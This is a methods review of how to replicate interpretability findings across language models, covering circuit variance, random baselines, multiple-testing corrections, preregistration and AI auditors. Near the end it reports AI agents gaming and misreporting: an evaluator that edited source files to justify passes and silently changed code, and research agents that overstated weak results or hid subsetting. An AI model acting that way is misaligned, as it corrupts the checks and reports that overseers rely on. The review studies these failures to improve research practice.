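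Macar and colleagues used the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to trace part of the detection mechanism in Gemma. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. A very large number of earlier features respond to injected directions and suppress the gates. Resetting the most important gates to the values they have without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the main gate responds much more weakly to injections.

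This could explain why the signal in Qwen fades in the last layers, but nobody has checked whether Qwen has the same gates. Work on smaller models points to different components. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. Zou and colleagues found a group of 32 heads in their three models that influences whether the model reports a position, and one or two later heads that help select which position. The tasks differ, and Zou and colleagues searched for the 32 heads as a group, so both accounts may be right.

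Refusal training also hides some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. The same change helped in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, though much less in OLMo. Removing a random direction generally didn't help. A replicator who gets a null result from a tuned model can try removing the refusal direction before concluding that the ability is absent. A success would show that the altered model can distinguish injections, but the null result would still hold for the model as released.

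## Telling a difference between models from noise and artefact

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in Llama, runs the same method on Gemma, and gets a different circuit. This is evidence of a difference between the models only if rerunning the method on Llama with new prompts would give roughly the same circuit as before. Often it would not. Some methods also find structure in networks that have learned nothing, and with those methods, agreement between two models is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

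### How much a circuit varies within one model

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) ran automated circuit discovery many times on each of three models: GPT-2 small and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than (the "1711 to 17" task) and choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun. The main method, EAP-IG, is a form of attribution patching. It scores each edge, or connection between components, using the gradient averaged over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt, then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

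They varied the data in three ways. In bootstrap resampling, they built 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also generated entirely new prompts and, separately, paraphrased the old ones. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

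$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two circuits have 10 edges each and share 7, they contain 13 different edges between them, and the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54.

| What changes | Average overlap, all results | Average overlap, IOI and Greater-Than only |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column averages the results for individual models over the two tasks that all three tests included. Circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. If a Llama circuit and a Gemma circuit overlapped that much, they would differ no more than circuits the method finds for the same model.

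The low bootstrap figure is puzzling because results from two bootstrap datasets should in theory differ about as much as results from two new datasets of the same size. Something else probably differed between the tests, and the quality of the circuits certainly did. In the base Llama, the IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% with new prompts.

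Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. On IOI, the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, 0.39 in the base Llama and 0.34 in the tuned one. But the two sizes come from different families, and with new prompts the base Llama's overlap was 0.86, close to GPT-2 small's 0.88. The tuned Llama's IOI circuits were also tiny in a test of different settings, with 3 to 12 edges. If two seven-edge circuits share six edges, their overlap is 6/8, or 0.75, already below the 0.8 that the paper tentatively suggests as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

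Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. The faster gradient estimates of these effects often varied by more than their average. The cut-off adds to the instability, because a small change in an edge's score can decide whether the edge is in the circuit.

The choice of settings can matter more than the data. On Greater-Than in the tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they combined scores and replaced activations found circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. Yet the two circuits were about equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

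*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an earlier paper by Méloux and colleagues, uses a toy model to show how this can happen. Components A and B each copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. A replicator who finds A in one model and B in another would report a difference, even if both models contain both components. More data would not help, but another intervention would. Setting B to 1 when the input is 0 changes the full model's output, while the circuit with only A predicts no change.

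### Resampling, rephrasing and single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) divides the variation into three parts. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes with a new sample of the same kind of prompts. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are worded differently. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's performance varies across individual prompts.

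Their method, CEAP, reduces resampling variance. Both CEAP and EAP-IG move the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ steps. At step $k$ they record an activation $a^k$ and the gradient $g^k$ of the model's score with respect to it. They differ in how they weight the gradients:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

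Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 9 to 10 over two steps, with gradients of 1 and 5. EAP-IG weights the gradients equally and gives 10 × 3 = 30. CEAP weights each gradient by the change in activation at that step and gives 1 × 9 + 5 × 1 = 14, which is lower because most of the change happens while the gradient is small.

Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and the two methods had similar faithfulness and used similar amounts of compute. CEAP is therefore a sensible default for a replicator, though it only reduces the noise and doesn't remove it.

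Variance across rephrasings may reflect real differences in mechanism rather than noise. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the verb task in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. The model seems to use different circuits for different wordings, so a circuit averaged over all templates may mix several mechanisms. They cite *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) as finding the same dependence on wording with another discovery method, and this dependence fits what Rai and colleagues saw when they tested circuits on variants of a task. Wu and colleagues also examined models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping this would merge the circuits. Overlap between templates rose, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose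 about as much.

This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, probably because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. When comparing models, it is safer to find a circuit for each template separately and compare results on the same template.

Sample-wise variance is mostly harmless, according to Wu and colleagues. They measure unfaithfulness as

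$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is how much the output score changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If the score changes by 4 in the model and 3.6 in the circuit, $U$ is 0.1. If it changes by 0.02 in the model and 0.42 in the circuit, $U$ is 20, although the circuit is off by 0.4 in both cases. Models with weak behaviour can therefore look as if they have worse circuits. Reporting the unscaled gap as well would expose this.

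### Recovering a known mechanism

Stable circuits can still be wrong. Researchers can check for this by using models whose mechanism they already know. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten small models from the InterpBench benchmark, each built to perform a specified computation, and four tasks with published circuits, including IOI and Greater-Than. It ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task.

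In eight of the ten InterpBench models, every method found circuits that matched the full model's answer at least 93% of the time on average. In the other two, plain EAP, which uses a single gradient, averaged 59% and 26%. This measures whether the circuits behave like the model, which is a weaker test than checking whether they contain the right edges.

The researchers then asked whether the better of two equally large circuits would have the higher faithfulness score. They counted a circuit as better if it matched the model's answers more often on new prompts or, for Greater-Than, if it completed the year correctly more often.

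| Discovery method | Wrong choices, published tasks | Average loss when wrong | Wrong choices, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% |

Most of these mistakes are minor, but they become serious when the researcher replaces the activations outside the circuit with zeros instead of values from another prompt. Among deliberately altered versions of the Greater-Than circuit, this change raised wrong choices from 4.4% to 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

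Geng and colleagues blame the artificial conditions in which the circuit runs. When they restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuit, the score switched to the better circuit in 96 of 100 selected cases. They tried up to 50 restorations for each case, so some successes were likely, though each success also had to hold on new prompts. It would be useful to know how often the same procedure reverses a *correct* choice.

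A replicator should use the same replacement method in every model and prefer values from other prompts to zeros. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that the manual circuits it examined, and most of the automated methods, reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. Replicators who keep only the prompts a model gets right will miss this difference, so the wrong answers are worth keeping as a separate test.

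### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against one kind of instability. They delete each prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the final circuit only if the method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. The procedure leaves out edges that the method selects inconsistently. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions about the other edges would stay the same after any $r$ additions, removals or substitutions of prompts, where

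$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau$ = 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.6, the paper's default for image models, the fraction is 1.17, so $r$ = 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one prompt. Deleting 90% of the prompts each time raises $r$ to 5, and deleting 99% raises it to 59, the largest value reported. A strong guarantee therefore needs a dataset so large that 1% of it is enough to find the circuit.

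In GPT-2 small, certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits, with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Running 1,000 repetitions took about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run because the software can reuse stored results, so the method is practical on one GPU.

The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, not a different discovery method, another way of replacing activations, or another model. Nobody has yet tested the approach on larger language models. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether the circuit is specific to the task. The heads and MLPs that Li and Subramani found in the circuits of all six tasks might well pass certification every time.

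### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested a great many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The *Dead Salmons* paper argues that interpretability has the same problem. It recommends the same remedy, running the whole analysis on something that cannot contain the mechanism, which for a language model means a copy with random weights.

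Some of the best evidence comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025), which compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated it. At the larger sizes, scores were similar for the trained models and their random copies. When the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. The random networks therefore pass on structure that is already in the text.

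In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which a replicator can compute without using a language model as a judge.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

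In the version with movable directions, a direction may still learn a good deal, because it can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and have a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated concept (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The paper's test on artificial data is more convincing. With realistic feature frequencies, three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9% of the true features while reproducing 71% of the variation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also found that two ordinary SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B can share as few as 30% of their features when only the seed differs. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak support for any claim that a particular feature exists. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one A100, so adding a randomised baseline roughly doubles the training time.

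Classifiers trained on activations have the same weakness. The *Dead Salmons* paper tested whether the layers of BERT encode the sentiment of film reviews. Classifiers on every layer easily beat chance, but none did significantly better than classifiers on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In Pythia 160M, a linear model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the embedding table alone with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to 0.38, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Without the random baseline, one would have credited the layers with knowledge that was mostly in the embeddings. Hollowell's baseline for emotion vectors showed the same thing.

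Each control answers a different question:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random layers with the trained embeddings | Any network of this shape would pass the structure on |
| Embedding table only | The structure is already in the words |
| Shuffled labels | The method is flexible enough to fit noise |
| Random directions of equal length | Any push this strong would have the effect |

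*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) shows why the last one matters even when a representation clearly exists. A classifier could tell hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly from a model's activations. But steering with concepts corrected a minority of the hazards the model had missed and made it miss most of the ones it had caught, which was no better than random perturbation. Random vectors were similarly useful in the concept injection experiments.

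These controls need few repetitions. After $B$ runs on random versions, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random runs that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

If the trained model beats all 20 random copies, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. Random copies need no training, and shuffling labels reuses saved activations.

### Correcting for layers and features

If a researcher ran independent tests on all 32 layers of a model and no layer had a real effect, the chance of at least one result with $p$ below 0.05 would be 81%. Testing all 32,768 features of an SAE under the same conditions would produce about 1,600 false positives. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for handling multiple tests in circuit research as something statisticians could still contribute, but the standard corrections already help.

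The simplest way to correct for testing many layers is to choose the layer on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 for 32 layers. If random copies of the model are the control, a p-value that small requires at least 639 copies. It takes much less compute to record the best layer's score in each random copy and compare the real model's best layer with those scores. Twenty copies are then enough, because each copy's best score is also picked from 32 layers. For thousands of features, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more useful. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by $m$, and accepts that result and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results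 at about 5%.

Corrections don't help if the answer really changes with depth. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Its hypothesis about truth directions held at some layers and failed at others, while the same hypothesis about sentiment held wherever the direction steered the model. Two teams could therefore test the same model at different layers and reach opposite conclusions about truth directions. Comparing whole curves over depth is better than comparing one layer from each model, and it also avoids giving the model with more layers more chances to produce a high score.

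### Comparing models on one GPU

The Jaccard index works within one model but not between Llama and Gemma, because their edges have no common numbering. To compare families, the researcher needs a quantity that means the same thing in both, such as the accuracy lost by removing each model's five most important heads. The researcher should repeat the search for those heads on every set of prompts, so that the variation includes the instability of the discovery method.

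Suppose a researcher does this in four small models from different developers, using five separate sets of prompts. The invented numbers in the table are the loss, in percentage points, beyond the loss from removing five random heads.

| Invented model | Five prompt sets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ash 3B | 52, 61, 47, 58, 57 | 55 |
| Birch 2B | 63, 70, 58, 66, 68 | 65 |
| Cedar 3B | 14, 22, 27, 18, 19 | 20 |
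| Elm 2B | 41, 33, 46, 39, 41 | 40 |

Results from runs on the same model have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a single run each on Ash and Birch could easily have given 61 and 58, which is the wrong order. With five runs each, the difference of 10 points has a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 17.5 and a p-value of 0.015. This is evidence that the two models differ on these prompts if the researcher planned only this comparison. If the researcher tested all six pairs of models, the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.09, and the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level.

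The prompt sets must not share prompts. With bootstrap datasets, the standard deviation across runs is already the standard error, and dividing it by the square root of the number of runs would make almost any difference look significant.

The researcher should then repeat the test with a second template. If Ash now averages 66 and Birch 57, the order has reversed, and the original difference was in how the models handle one kind of sentence. Four models, five prompt sets and two templates make 40 runs, which take between one and four hours at *CircuitKIT*'s run times for models of this size.

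A claim about language models in general has to treat the four models as the sample, not the thousands of prompts. The average loss over the table is 45 points. Its 95% interval is 43 to 47 if the 20 prompt sets are the sample, which is correct for these four models only, and 14 to 76 if the models are the sample. More prompts would hardly narrow the second interval, since nearly all of the spread is between models. Ten models with the same spread would narrow it to about 31 to 59.

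Yes-or-no findings, such as whether a model has a given mechanism, have the same limit. The table shows the largest share of all models that could still lack the mechanism, at 95% confidence, when every model tested has it.

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | Share of models that could lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the researcher drew the models at random. As Trott points out, developers build models for particular commercial or research purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample of those that could exist. The six Gemma 2 models that Hollowell compared also provide much less evidence than six independent models would. On a fixed budget, adding a model from a fifth developer usually strengthens a general claim more than running another thousand prompts on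 the first four models.

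## Recording, releasing and checking a replication

Corrections for multiple tests work only if the reader knows how many analyses the researcher ran and which choices came before the results. Papers often leave this out. Hollowell's two studies of emotion vectors record it in unusual detail, including where the record fell short. One person did both studies, so other small projects could use the same practices.

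### Where each setting came from

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* has a table that gives each parameter one of three labels. A setting is "inherited" if Anthropic stated the value and Hollowell used it. It is "target inherited" if Anthropic stated a criterion that Hollowell had to turn into a number for Gemma. It is "ours" if Anthropic described the step without specifying it. A few rows show the range:

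| Setting | Value in Gemma 2 27B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens averaged in each story | From the 50th onward | Inherited |
| Number of emotion families | 10 | Inherited |
| Layer | 31 of 46 | Target inherited |
| Positive end of each component | Set by anchor emotions such as "happy" | Ours |
| Emotions used to fit the PCA | All 171 | Ours |

Hollowell also made it a rule not to tune inherited settings to make Gemma's results match Claude's, since searching over layers, for instance, can produce a match by chance.

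The table shows where the replicator had room to choose. Its last row matters most because the arousal result depends on it. According to the table, an earlier version of the analysis used only the 45 emotions with human ratings. Hollowell gives a sensible reason for switching to all 171, that the rest of the analysis uses them, and says that results in Gemma did not influence the decision. Still, the switch moved the result towards Claude's. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, which removes most of the worry.

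### What papers on closed models leave out

Original papers most often omit layer numbers and the full set of stimuli. Anthropic's papers on emotion vectors, the Jacobian lens and injected concepts all give layer positions in Claude as fractions of its depth. Hollowell had to fill in at least five missing details to replicate the emotion vectors.

| Missing detail | Substitute | Remaining doubt |
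|---|---|---|
| Layer number | Two-thirds of Gemma's depth | A nearby layer may give a different answer |
| Stories | 205,200 new ones from the original prompt | A gap could come from the stories or the model |
| Neutral dialogues | 500 new ones from the original prompt | They may remove different components |
| Code | A new pipeline | Small differences in method may remain |
| Sign of each component | Anchor emotions chosen beforehand | None, since the sign is arbitrary |

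The stories are the largest remaining source of doubt. Generating a second, smaller set and running it through Gemma would show how much the results change when only the stories change.

Sometimes the original paper contradicts itself. In Anthropic's emotion paper, a caption gives the first two components' shares of the variance as 26% and 15%, but the axes of several figures give 27% and 14%. Hollowell quoted 27% and 14% as approximate and later used the one-point discrepancy to decide how small a difference to ignore.

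### Deciding what counts before the run

The first study listed in advance what would count as failure, such as the geometry not stabilising across layers or related emotions not forming coherent families. But Hollowell set no numerical thresholds, so two readers could disagree about whether the same families were coherent.

For the second study, which compared six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell wrote a preregistration on 20 July 2026, before extracting vectors from the five models that were new. It gave predicted directions, the kind of test for each measure, and floors, meaning the smallest changes that would count. The floor for a change in a correlation was 0.15. To get it, Hollowell started from the standard error of the difference between two correlations, each based on 45 emotions, on a transformed scale called Fisher's $z$:

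$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{45-3} + \frac{1}{45-3}} \approx 0.22$$

For correlations near 0.6, multiplying by $1 - 0.6^2$ converts this back to about 0.14, which Hollowell rounded up. Chance alone produces a difference of at least one standard error about a third of the time, so the study also required most results to pass a significance test with the Holm correction. The correction compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

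Some results met only one of the two requirements, so Hollowell did not count them as findings. Instruction tuning lowered the second component's share of the variance by 0.32 points, which was statistically significant but below the one-point floor. The arousal correlation rose by 0.17 from the smallest base model to the largest, which exceeded the floor, but its p-value was 0.24.

The study labels each analysis as registered, pre-stated (planned later, but before that analysis ran) or unregistered. An appendix sets the predictions beside the outcomes, including several that failed and a few registered measures that the paper never reports. It also shows what the preregistration missed:

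- **Timing.** Hollowell already knew the results for the 27-billion-parameter base model, and chose the exact list of tests for each correction after extracting the new vectors, though before grading any comparison.
- **A missing threshold.** One separately filed prediction had no cut-off. The p-value came out at 0.056, and Hollowell then adopted 0.05, so the prediction failed. A cut-off of 0.10 would have turned it into a success.
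- **A fragile pass.** Two results on how stable the geometry is across late layers cleared their floor, but both depended on the last layer of one model. Without that layer, the effect of tuning vanished and the effect of size changed sign.

The last case is a good reason to repeat any comparison over a band of layers with each layer left out in turn.

Hollowell also released a hash of the preregistration, which is a short code computed from the file. Almost any change to the file changes the code. A replicator should post the hash publicly before producing any results, because otherwise it doesn't prove that the plan came first.

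### What to release when some of it is closed

Hollowell released the emotion vectors, so anyone can repeat the main geometric analyses without a GPU. The release omits the stories but includes the prompt, topics and scripts used to generate them. Newly generated stories will differ, so reproducing the exact published numbers requires starting from the vectors. The evaluation text comes from four datasets with their own licences, so Hollowell released the script that assembles it and a hash of the finished file instead of the text itself. The script did not specify which version of each dataset to download. If a dataset has since changed, readers can use the hash to detect the mismatch but not to recover the original text.

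Models need the same care, because a developer can replace the files published under a model's name. The second study gives the exact revision of each of its six checkpoints, such as c5ebcd40 for the 2-billion-parameter base model, and Hollowell verified the weight files. When Hollowell extracted the 27-billion-parameter base model's vectors again, they matched the earlier ones to about one part in a billion in all 24 checks.

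A compute statement should name the hardware as well as the hours. The six models took about 20 hours in total. Moving to a newer accelerator changed the cosine similarities for individual stories in the fourth decimal place, so a difference that small between two studies is not meaningful. The record should also include random seeds, software versions and scripts. Hollowell had to rewrite three of the scripts afterwards from the procedure recorded in their outputs, and the new versions reproduced the stored results exactly.

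Keeping the whole analysis in one pipeline makes such losses less likely. *MURANO* presents a library in which researchers build an experiment from steps such as recording activations, computing a direction and steering with it. Each step specifies the named results it needs and produces. The library checks the inputs before running a step and warns if two steps would write to the same name. It also labels components consistently, so one step can pass "head 3 of layer 5" to another without conversion. Patching every head in GPT-2 small took 17 statements, compared with 35 in the lower-level library it is built on.

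That test recovered the three main name movers and two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Patching the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend lowered the score for two of the name movers, as expected, but raised it slightly for the third. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with averages barely changed the score, from 3.48 to 3.52, probably because the backup heads took over.

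These examples show that the library can express known experiments, but they don't test whether a stranger can rerun one. The library also skips results it can't save, usually with a warning, so a researcher should open the saved files on another machine before relying on them.

### Checking research by running it

Reading a paper carefully will not reveal that its code fails. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build an evaluator that reads the research and runs its code. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects: ten replications of known work and ten investigations of open questions, all carried out by AI agents, and ten code repositories by human researchers.

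The evaluator uses a three-part checklist. To check coherence, it compares the plan, code, results and conclusions. To check reproducibility, a fresh session repeats the experiment without access to the report, and another agent checks whether the new numbers fall within 5% of the old ones. To check generalisability, the evaluator gets up to three attempts to find another model or new data on which the finding holds. Bai and colleagues ran everything three times and passed an item only if it passed every time. Three of them also applied the same checklist independently, one person per project.

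| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Human-found failures that the evaluator also found | 67 of 87 |
| Failures that only the evaluator found | 51 |
| Agreement with the human experts | above 80% |
| Agreement when the evaluator could not run code | about 45% |
| Average time for a human expert | 2.2 hours |
| Typical time for the evaluator | under 30 minutes, or about an hour for human repositories |

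The agreement figure is less impressive than it looks. The evaluator marked roughly a quarter of the checklist items as failed and the humans marked fewer, so an evaluator that passed every item would also have agreed with the humans about 80% of the time. It is more informative that the evaluator caught 67 of the 87 failures the humans found. Some of the 51 extra failures it marked may be trivial, because it often flagged repeated blocks of code that the humans accepted.

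Other errors are serious. In one project, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In another, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its IOI circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. None of the 20 agent-run projects passed the item on statistical uncertainty, compared with 60% of the human repositories. The humans caught a different kind of error, such as an average that came from only one task.

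In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access. It also tended to pass ambiguous items and sometimes silently changed code it was supposed to copy. One successful example in a new model is enough to pass its generalisability test, which makes the test too easy to support a claim of transfer.

### Agents as replicators

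An agent that remembers a published result can appear to replicate it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of six published circuits and had to work out what each component does. Its answers were fairly close to the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude directly about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running anything. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task. GPT-5, which graded the answers, could also recall the circuit.

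To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI fell substantially only when the shuffled part exceeded 70%. The agent must therefore have used the evidence to some extent, but it could have stayed accurate with less shuffling either because it remembered the answer or because enough signal remained in the results. Testing the agent on a new model only partly removes the effect of memory. Head numbers remembered from GPT-2 are useless in Llama, but an agent that remembers the heads' roles can still guess what it should find.

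Published answers aren't always right. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would have lost marks because its answer disagreed with the paper.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten agent configurations on 20 tasks that involved finding and testing SAE features. The agents came close to the expert baseline at separating a concept from similar ones, but were far behind it at steering and often misinterpreted their own measurements. A person checking an agent's work should therefore start with the steering results.

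### When the auditor shares the author's blind spots

Before submitting the first emotion study, Hollowell gave a new session of Claude Opus 4.8 the released files but none of the reasoning behind the analysis, and asked it to refute each headline number by recomputing it. It reproduced every number it could check. The second study had seven such audits, which also reproduced everything they checked. In some of them, the auditor wrote down its own numbers before seeing the published ones. Verification did turn up one error, a range of scores that omitted the largest models.

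The first audit started from the finished vectors. If the extraction script had averaged the wrong tokens, the audit would have reproduced the mistake. The later re-extraction might not have caught it either, because it followed the same pipeline. Running a separately written extraction script on a few hundred stories would take only minutes of GPU time and would test the step that the audit missed.

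Another limit Hollowell acknowledges is that the auditors and the analyses used the same family of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement on 71 models in which two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

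An auditor from another developer may not solve this. Pavlíček and colleagues had models check 300 real-world claims against fixed evidence and varied which model audited the findings. Neither a larger auditor nor one from another family made the verdicts more reliable or more independent. Adding more auditors may not help much either. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), an analysis of nine leading models from seven families, used as judges, found that they were worth only about two independent votes. The usual formula is

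$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce them to two.

These studies concern judgements about answers, whereas an auditor that recomputes a correlation also gets feedback from the code. Shared blind spots should therefore matter less for arithmetic than for questions such as whether the researcher chose the right control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of analyses contain a serious error and an independent auditor catches 80% of those. After a clean audit, the chance of an error is about 5%. If the auditor shares the author's assumptions and so cannot detect half of the errors, but still catches 80% of the rest, the chance is about 13%. A second clean audit by the same model lowers it only to about 12%, so asking a person to look at the controls is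 a better use of the time.

### A checklist for judging a replication

The items run roughly from those that should change a reader's confidence most to those that should change it least.

1. **Does the method fail when it should?** Look for random directions, shuffled labels or an untrained copy of the model.
2. **Could the test have succeeded?** A null result needs a model that can do the task and evidence that the method works on a known case.
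3. **Does the evidence match the claim?** A classifier can't show that a model uses a direction, and steering can't show that two models use the same algorithm.
4. **Is the difference larger than the variation within one model?** New prompts or seeds should not produce a gap of the same size.
5. **Did the researcher fix the criteria first?** The best evidence is a dated public plan with a numerical threshold.
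6. **Does the result survive small changes?** Try a neighbouring layer, another wording, or the same analysis with one layer left out.
7. **Has anyone repeated it from the raw inputs?** Separate code by another person is worth more than several audits that start from the same processed files.
8. **Can a reader see every departure from the original?** A table of inherited and new settings shows where to look for the cause of a disagreement.
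9. **Are the files complete?** Exact model revisions, prompts, seeds and software versions don't make a claim true, but without them other people may be unable to find out why it is false.
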